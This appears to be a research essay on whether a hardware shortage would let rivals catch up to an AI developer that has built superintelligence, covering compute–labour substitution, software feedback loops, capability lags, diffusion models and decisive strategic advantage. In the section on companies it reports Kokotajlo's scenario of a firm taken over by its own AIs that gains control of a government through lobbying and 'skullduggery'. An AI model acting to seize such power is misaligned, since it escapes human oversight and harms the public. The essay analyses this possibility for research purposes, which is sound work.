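In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other in AI companies. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Companies should have shifted heavily towards compute as its price fell if the two inputs can easily replace each other, but changed their mix little if each is useless without the other.

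Their results support opposite conclusions, depending on what they count as the input. They express substitution as σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so σ is below 1 when ρ is negative. When the input is compute, σ is 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace it. When the input is the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, the estimate is −0.10. σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that more labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

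The data are not enough to tell which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the ratio changed much over the years, the second estimate could be badly wrong. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), 22 researchers including Davidson, Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki describe the evidence on compute as mixed. They think the answer depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments as frontier models grow.

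### How much compute past discoveries took

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute their inventors used in the experiments they published. The experiments for the Transformer, the 2017 design underlying nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 at its full rated speed could do in 11 hours.

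About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s, and about half would have been possible under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2. Nine needed almost no computation because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, so the inventors didn't have to train a model to check the result. Some of these still needed many chips for short tests. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, needed negligible FLOP but required hardware with a combined speed of 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, equal to about 50 H100s.

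The figures leave out failed experiments, which could have taken much more compute than the successes. They also omit most later tests at larger scale and everything that companies kept secret. Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the total grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical one would take 10^24 FLOP in 2028. This is still small compared with a large developer's resources. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, running at a third of their rated speed, could do that much computation in about half an hour.

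Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and validate. If so, Barnett's count understates the compute that innovation requires, because it gives minor improvements the same weight as major ones.

A reply to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* on the forum LessWrong disputes the history, saying that researchers first found the three largest advances in the study with about 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of a frontier training run. These advances were the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and a more efficient form of attention called multi-query attention. The reply accepts that improvements may help large models more than small ones, but argues that what matters is whether small experiments can predict which improvements will work at scale. Barnett's estimate supports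 the reply in the case of the Transformer. Researchers who find a promising idea with little compute may still not know whether it is worth a billion-dollar training run, and a developer in a hurry might have to start the run without knowing.

### Three feedback loops

AI can speed up its own development through hardware as well as software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI improves and how long each round takes.

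| Loop | What AI would do | Main delay in each round | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The research of AI companies | About 3 months to train a model | About 50% | About 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | The research of companies such as Nvidia and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and make chips | About 65% | About 10^6-fold |
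| Chip production | All the work of building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 10^5-fold on Earth |

The probabilities assume that AI has fully automated the relevant work and that laws or conflicts don't interfere. The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. If robots can build everything needed for more robots and factories, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots makes growth faster. Software progress may not accelerate, because each discovery may make the next one harder.

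For a developer short of chips, however, the order of the delays matters most. Software is the only loop that can repeat several times within a year. New chip designs might help somewhat later, since some can go straight into existing factories. Robots that build factories would come too late for a shortage that lasts 20 months. Forethought describes one scenario in which software improves explosively at first but slows after a gain of about a thousandfold, and further progress has to wait for the slower hardware loops. Even a gain of that size would be far more than enough to overcome a hundredfold shortage.

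Forethought's estimate of how far software could improve is unreliable. Its summary gives about 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but the underlying calculation gives 12. The calculation assumes that the first AI as capable as top human experts takes 10^29 FLOP to train. A person learns with about 10^24 FLOP, so training could become 100,000 times (five orders of magnitude) as efficient before it matched the brain. Forethought then adds seven orders of magnitude for improvements beyond the brain, "with very wide uncertainty".

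The five orders of magnitude below the brain depend on two unknown numbers, the compute needed to train such an AI and the human total. If 10^27 FLOP, roughly the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, were enough for the AI, only three of the five orders would remain. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain moves the human total up or down by two orders. There is even less evidence for the seven orders above the brain. But the estimate leaves out gains outside training, such as better ways of using a finished model.

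A high limit on software improvement also doesn't mean that progress will be fast. If software improved threefold a year, it would take 25 years to improve by 12 orders of magnitude. Ending a tenfold shortage requires only one order of magnitude, so the limit would not prevent it even if Forethought's estimate were a billion times too high.

### How strong the software loop is

The software loop accelerates without more hardware only if AI adds to research faster than ideas become harder to find. Researchers summarise this as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last when r is above 1, and progress gradually slows when r is below 1.

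Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would reach ten times today's pace about a year and a half after full automation. The estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, who say in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the whole debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

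Forethought's own simulation shows how much such results depend on their assumptions. The simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds the compute for experiments constant and lets research labour grow in proportion to software quality. Davidson wrote in a reply to Epoch AI that Forethought's earlier report assumed ρ = 0, which means compute sets no hard limit, and that this value is probably a bit too high.

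Better hardware could help a software loop that is too weak on its own. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other fields. Growth became explosive within six years, partly because higher output paid for more research. Six years is long compared with the delays calculated above, so this result matters more for the long run than for a sudden shortage.

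Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is already, while people still do much of the research. They multiply three quantities:

- how much software efficiency rises when research effort rises by 1%;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes one point more capable;
- how many points more capable AI becomes when software efficiency rises.

In one analysis, AI progress accelerates without more people or chips if AI improves research enough to speed up its own development. The analysis measures capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. It assumes that software efficiency grows about as fast as the resources for research, because both have roughly tripled each year. It also estimates that each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points to the index. On these figures, progress accelerates only if each added point increases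 research effort by more than about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if switching from one to the other made Anthropic's research 15% more productive. The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain.

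The gap between 9% and 15% is uncertain because it depends on the disputed rate of software progress. If software efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the highest estimate in their collection, while research inputs only tripled, the threshold drops to about 7% and the loop is already strong enough. If efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18%. These thresholds follow from their formula, but a fair test would also need newer figures for research inputs, which have probably grown faster lately. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

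Cunningham and Whitfill, who work at METR, call the calculation "very loose" in a METR (2026) note. They describe several bottlenecks that might end an acceleration early, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite figures from Anthropic, where in March 2026 AI did 1% of the research work with people supervising it only in broad terms. By August the share was 26%.

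Others expect the loop to weaken as it grows. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding more AI agents and compute to a problem will bring more repetition and waste, so progress will be closer to linear than explosive. Cunningham and colleagues raise a different possibility, that AI might become very good at narrow tasks with checkable answers, including much of the work of making models more efficient, without improving as fast at other tasks.

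All these measurements concern models that still need people to direct most of the research. The five-step argument supposes a shortage that begins only after somebody has built a superintelligence, which would by definition be far better at AI research than the people and models behind today's figures. Its developer's software would probably improve faster than threefold a year. A tenfold shortage would then last less than 11 months, unless experiments turn out to need frontier-scale compute.

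## Whether rivals would catch up during the delay

A tenfold shortage of hardware might delay a developer by a few months to about 20 months. To catch up in that time, a rival would have to learn how to build the system and acquire enough chips to run it. The delay would help a rival much more with learning to build the system than with acquiring the chips.

### The lag in knowledge

Outsiders can't see how much one company knows that another doesn't, so they compare finished models. The easiest comparison is between open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. Researchers measure how much earlier a closed model came out than an open model of the same ability.

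In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. It had earlier estimated the gap at three months. Both estimates are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the gap averaged 8 points in the later one. Four months may be too low, because OpenAI took more than eight months to gain 8 points, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, just above the 150 that GPT-5 had scored eight months earlier.

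Other tests give similar or longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On these tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

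Four to eight months is therefore a reasonable range, but it applies mostly to Chinese companies, which make the leading open models. The big American developers are much closer to one another. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in March and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in April, and their scores on Epoch AI's index are within half a point of each other.

All these lags are measured between public releases. A developer may use a model internally for months before selling it, and would have good reasons to keep a superintelligence to itself. Rivals would then have less to learn from, and their lag could be longer than any measured so far.

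### The lag in hardware

No one seems to have published how many months one developer's hardware is behind another's, but the lag can be calculated from their stocks of computing power at the end of 2025. If every developer's computing power grows by the same factor each year, the formula for the length of a shortage also gives the lag, with the leader's stock divided by the rival's in place of the shortage.

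The table applies this to the median estimates from Epoch AI, taking OpenAI as the leader and assuming fourfold yearly growth.

| Rival | Stock compared with OpenAI's | Months behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 91% | 0.8 |
| Anthropic | 68% | 3.3 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 57% | 4.8 |
| SpaceXAI | 35% | 9.0 |

These results are only as accurate as the estimates they use. Across Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind, the company ranges from nearly five months behind OpenAI's median to more than three months ahead of it. Slower growth makes every lag longer. At threefold growth, SpaceXAI would be 11 months behind.

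The size of the shortage doesn't affect these lags. If a superintelligence needed ten times OpenAI's stock of chips, OpenAI would have enough after 20 months, Anthropic after 23 and SpaceXAI after 29. If it needed a hundred times as much, the waits would be 40, 43 and 49 months.

However, a shortage would give rivals time to learn. If chips were plentiful, a rival eight months behind in knowledge would start running its own superintelligence eight months after the leader. In a tenfold shortage, it would know how to build the system by month 8, while the leader was still waiting for hardware. From then on, its lag would depend only on hardware. A rival with Google DeepMind's stock of chips would start less than a month after the leader, and one with Anthropic's stock about three months after. A rival with SpaceXAI's stock would start nine months after, slightly worse off than if chips were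 plentiful.

At most, step 5 of the argument supports the claim that after a long enough shortage, how far a rival trails the leader depends on its hardware rather than its knowledge. The shortage helps rivals that are short of ideas but have plenty of chips, but not those with good ideas and few chips. Even then, it helps only if rivals learn what the leader knows while they wait.

### Gan's model of a follower

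Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a way to think about that learning. Gan, an economist, is interested in whether the United States and China could agree to pause AI development, so he asks how long a country that stopped would stay ahead of one that didn't. His follower makes progress in two ways:

follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

The gap is the difference in capability between leader and follower. The second term is diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods to the follower, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the follower catches up in

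ln(1 + u) / δ months,

where u is the progress the follower first gets from diffusion divided by the progress it gets from its own research.

Gan starts with a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. In the constant-speed version, these two numbers imply that u is about 3.9 and δ about 13% a month. If the gap is 100 units, the follower's own research closes about 3.4 units a month and diffusion at first closes another 13.3. At that combined speed the follower would catch up in six months, but diffusion slows as the gap narrows because there is less left to copy. When the gap is down to 50 units, diffusion closes fewer than 7 a month, and near the end the follower relies almost entirely on its own research. It therefore needs less than four months to close the first half of the gap and more than eight to close the second.

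Gan took the 12 months and the six-month lag as assumptions from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, and then worked out how much diffusion there would have to be for both to be true. Diffusion would have to supply about 80% of the follower's progress at the start. The share would be 94% if the follower were four months behind and 58% if it were eight months behind. He calls the numbers illustrative, and nobody has measured the share directly.

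His full model adds compute that doubles every six months and AI that speeds up research as it improves. In that version, the follower's own research is so weak that the leader could match it with 1.7% of its compute. None of the American developers in the table is nearly that short of chips.

Gan also considers a follower that has all the leader's compute and copies nothing. If it is six months behind, it catches a halted leader in 4.4 months. It needs less than six because compute has grown since the leader was at the same stage. For a follower that relies only on its own research, his formula for the time in months is

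ln(1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) / κ) / γ.

Here L is the lag in months and κ is the follower's research capacity as a fraction of the leader's. Gan assumes that research capacity grows with the square root of compute and so doubles every year. This makes γ equal to ln(2)/12. Anthropic, with 68% of OpenAI's compute, would have 83% of its research capacity.

Applied to the chips each company held at the end of 2025, Gan's formula gives 4.6 months for Google DeepMind, 5.3 for Anthropic and 6.9 for SpaceXAI to make up a six-month lag on a halted OpenAI. These figures are not Gan's own results, and they assume that each company devotes the same share of its chips to research. Any copying would shorten these times.

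#### A leader that slows down

A developer short of hardware would keep working, because it would still have all its chips and more would keep arriving. But it wouldn't have enough to run its best system as widely as it wanted.

The leader might still slow its research by moving chips to other work. In the 100-unit example, its normal speed is 16.7 units a month. Because speed varies with the square root of research chips, it could move three quarters of them and still advance at half that speed. The gap would then shrink towards 37 units and level off, because at that distance the follower's research and copying together would only match the leader's progress. The leader would stay ahead, but if it later halted altogether, the follower would catch up in less than seven months instead of 12.

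In general, a follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. In Gan's full model, the leader normally uses 50% of its compute for research but can stay ahead with less than 1%, because the follower has far less research capacity. If the two had equal research capacity, the follower would eventually overtake a leader that slowed down at all, unless the leader reached its goal first.

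A follower can also overtake a halted leader and still lose. In one of Gan's cases, the leader waits 36 months before it restarts, and the follower passes it well before then. The leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at 13% of the speed the leader's would from the same position.

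For the five-step argument, the weak follower is probably the wrong comparison among American companies and a better one for a country or company with very few chips. The model also assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate, so a follower with a chance to catch up can't invest more to buy chips faster.

### How rivals learn from a leader

The AI Futures Project thinks secrets leak so easily that no large gap in methods can last long. A company can learn a good deal about a competitor's AI by talking to it or by reading published papers and technical documents about it. It can also hire the competitor's leading researchers and ask them how things were done. The group thinks this is why all the big companies in the United States and China are within about a year of each other.

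Followers can also come close to the leaders' results with less hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the capabilities index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. By these estimates, Moonshot came close to GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the training compute, less than six months after GPT-5's release.

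Some of that saving may come from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a better one. A model trained this way may do well on common tasks, for which there are many examples to learn from, and badly on rare and difficult ones. The British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's later Kimi K3 on 41 vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, and the article's headline suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. Distillation also requires access to the better model, which its developer could refuse.

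A rival could catch up faster by stealing the leader's weights. It would have the finished system at once, though it would still need the chips to run it. In *AI 2027*, China steals both algorithmic secrets and finished weights but never quite closes the gap.

A leader can try to stop the leaks, but this would slow its own progress somewhat. The AI Futures Project expects both countries to tighten security greatly but doubts that they can impose the strictest measures, because many researchers would quit if they were moved to a military base without their phones. Secrecy would still help the leader. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3. Slowing diffusion has the larger effect partly because the follower in his model depends on copying.

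### What a leader could do with the delay

If the leader can run even some copies of its system, it can use them to improve its software, so its hardware shortage ends sooner than anyone else's.

Suppose OpenAI has a tenth of the hardware it needs, and everyone's hardware quadruples each year. OpenAI's system improves its own software tenfold a year, while Anthropic's improves its own threefold. OpenAI then has enough hardware after 7.5 months and Anthropic after 13, a lag of 5.5 months. If their software were equal, the lag would be at most 3.3 months. If Anthropic could copy each of OpenAI's improvements immediately, the lag would be 1.2 months. Leaks therefore matter as much during the hardware shortage as before it.

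The leader would lose this advantage if it didn't have enough hardware to run even one copy. But the estimates of hardware needs make that unlikely, and a developer that can't run as many copies as it wants could still assign the ones it has to AI research.

A leader could also rent chips from its rivals, as Anthropic and Google already do from SpaceX, and this can change the hardware lags substantially. If the chips in Colossus 1 had moved from SpaceXAI to Anthropic at the end of 2025, Anthropic's lag behind OpenAI would have fallen from 3.3 months to 1.4, and SpaceXAI's would have grown from nine months to about 15.

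In that case a follower rented the chips, which brought it closer to the leader. If the leader were the one with the money to rent them, its lead would widen. Much would depend on what the owner of the chips knew. An owner that thought its customer had built a superintelligence might prefer to keep the chips, or ask for access to the system as part of the price. A leader that had kept its success quiet could rent them at the ordinary rate.

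### Whether a short lead is enough

So far, catching up has meant having a similar system within a few months of the leader. Whether that is soon enough depends on what the leader can do in those months.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A project has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", a definition quoted by Mateusz in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis. In the scenario usually associated with Bostrom, one project's AI improves itself too quickly for anyone else to respond. If this happened in days, a rival three months behind would be as badly placed as one three years behind.

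Others expected slower progress spread over many projects, which they thought would prevent any one project from dominating. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one still could. He accepted, for the sake of argument, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's view that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. Several times in the last 300 years, he argued, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years before. In naval warfare, a single new ship could sometimes beat an entire fleet of the older type. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of three years to about four months would give the same advantage.

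By this reasoning, a four-month lead would be decisive only if progress were about 90 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, and an eight-month lead only if it were about 45 times as fast. For a lead of 0.8 months, which is Google DeepMind's hardware lag, progress would have to be more than 400 times as fast. A hardware shortage that cut the leader's advantage from months to weeks could therefore affect whether the lead was decisive.

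To explain how a project could keep its lead, Kokotajlo supposed that the leading companies would "go quiet", using public research while keeping their own discoveries secret. Spies and leaks would not become 10 or 100 times as effective just because research had sped up. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to make its first bomb. Followers might form a coalition and share their research, but he thought this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI progress comes largely from a few talented people talking face to face.

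#### Kokotajlo's correction

He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time in this argument. If the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 30 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If everyone starts working ten times as fast, the same 90 ideas put it less than four months ahead.

If a leader and its rival each make all their own discoveries, the rival stays the same amount of time behind even as both speed up. Kokotajlo compares them to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If most of the leader's progress comes from public research that its rival can also use, its lead in time shrinks as general progress speeds up. He concludes that the more widely progress is spread, the less likely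 anyone is to gain a decisive advantage.

He still believes that a short lead could be enough if progress is fast. He guesses that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. OpenAI used about 28% of the computing power of the five large American developers at the end of 2025. Its share of the relevant research would be close to 30% if research is proportional to computing power and the five developers do nearly all of it, but both assumptions favour the leader.

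The correction makes a hardware shortage look more useful to rivals, as long as research stays open. The correction matters less if a superintelligence does the leader's research, because the leader would then produce most of its new ideas itself.

#### Leads that grow and leads that fade

Leads in technology have usually faded. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, asks what could make a lead in AGI grow instead. He models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in technology, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. Better technology leads to wider use, which brings experience and income, and the income pays for more hardware. Imitation counters this feedback by narrowing the technology gap. If the feedback is stronger than imitation, even a modest lead grows until the follower can no longer catch up.

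Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 combinations of assumptions and gives the main results in an article also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*. Between 40% and 60% of the runs ended with the leader's income 100 times the follower's and the gap still growing. In 96% of those, AI that sped up its own development played a part. The other 82 runs reached that gap mostly through what he calls the hardware moat, in which the leader spends its extra income on more chips that earn it still more income. This can happen even if the technology itself spreads fairly freely.

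The hardware moat is nearly the opposite of step 5, because scarce chips can protect a leader able to outspend its rivals on them.

Sytsma's percentages are shares of the combinations he tried, not probabilities. He assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and stays under control, and he measures income, not military power. His model also plays out over a longer period than the shortages discussed here. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years in runs where AI accelerated its own progress, though some of these took only three, and about 14.5 years in the other runs. A 20-month delay would therefore come early in the process, when Sytsma finds that followers have the best chance of changing the result.

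### Companies

A company with a short lead over its competitors is still subject to a government that has an army and can seize its data centres. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated, but he did not think the same of smaller entities such as corporations.

Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight its government. Small groups often gain control of large ones, and he imagined a company gaining control of the US government through AI-improved lobbying and activism, "and maybe some skullduggery". He usually had in mind a company whose own AIs had already taken it over. If such influence is the danger, a competitor that builds a similar system three months later may be too late, because it might not be able to remove the first company from its position.

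In ordinary business, a three-month lead matters less, because customers move between the leading models and no developer has yet made such a lead permanent. Among the large American companies, knowledge lags and most hardware lags are short. A shortage lasting a year or more would therefore probably leave several of them with similar systems at nearly the same time, unless the leader's software had improved much faster than theirs.

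### The United States and China

The hardware gap between countries is larger. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and it expected those shares to stay roughly the same through 2027. These figures are old, but the group doesn't seem to have replaced them with a newer national estimate in its argument. If the world's stock of these chips tripled every year, as it did in 2025, a country with a fifth as many as another would be nearly 18 months behind.

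National totals can mislead because no single project has all of a country's chips. In the group's scenario, China puts 10% of the world's chips into one national project, while the leading American company has 15% to 20%. By the same calculation, the Chinese project is only four to eight months behind that company in hardware. In the scenario itself, China is three to six months behind in AI through 2028.

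The group doesn't think Chinese researchers could make up for the missing chips. China might have two to four times as much talent, but researchers need compute to test their ideas. In the group's model, having a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best in the field, made progress only 25 times as fast. If only the leader could work at that speed, it would make about eight years of progress at the ordinary rate during a four-month lead.

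China could narrow the gap by making its own chips, but it is short of the advanced machines that only ASML produces. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of chips by the early 2030s if the United States continues to enforce its export controls poorly, and not until the late 2030s if enforcement becomes strict. A shortage that began in 2027 and lasted 20 months would end before either date. A much longer shortage would favour China, and the group agrees that China will be in a strong position if the rapid phase of AI progress does not begin until the 2030s.

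Even a large American lead might not amount to domination. Mateusz points out that the United States failed to achieve its aims in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq against far weaker opponents, and China is much stronger than any of them. These wars were fought between human armies, so they are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, but they suggest that a country could have enough power to win a war and still be unable to impose its will without unacceptable losses.

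Unlike a rival company, a rival state could also launch an attack. Mateusz warns that if China thought the United States was close to a decisive advantage, it might attack first to prevent that. A hardware shortage that China knew about would give it more time to catch up or, if it couldn't, to consider an attack.
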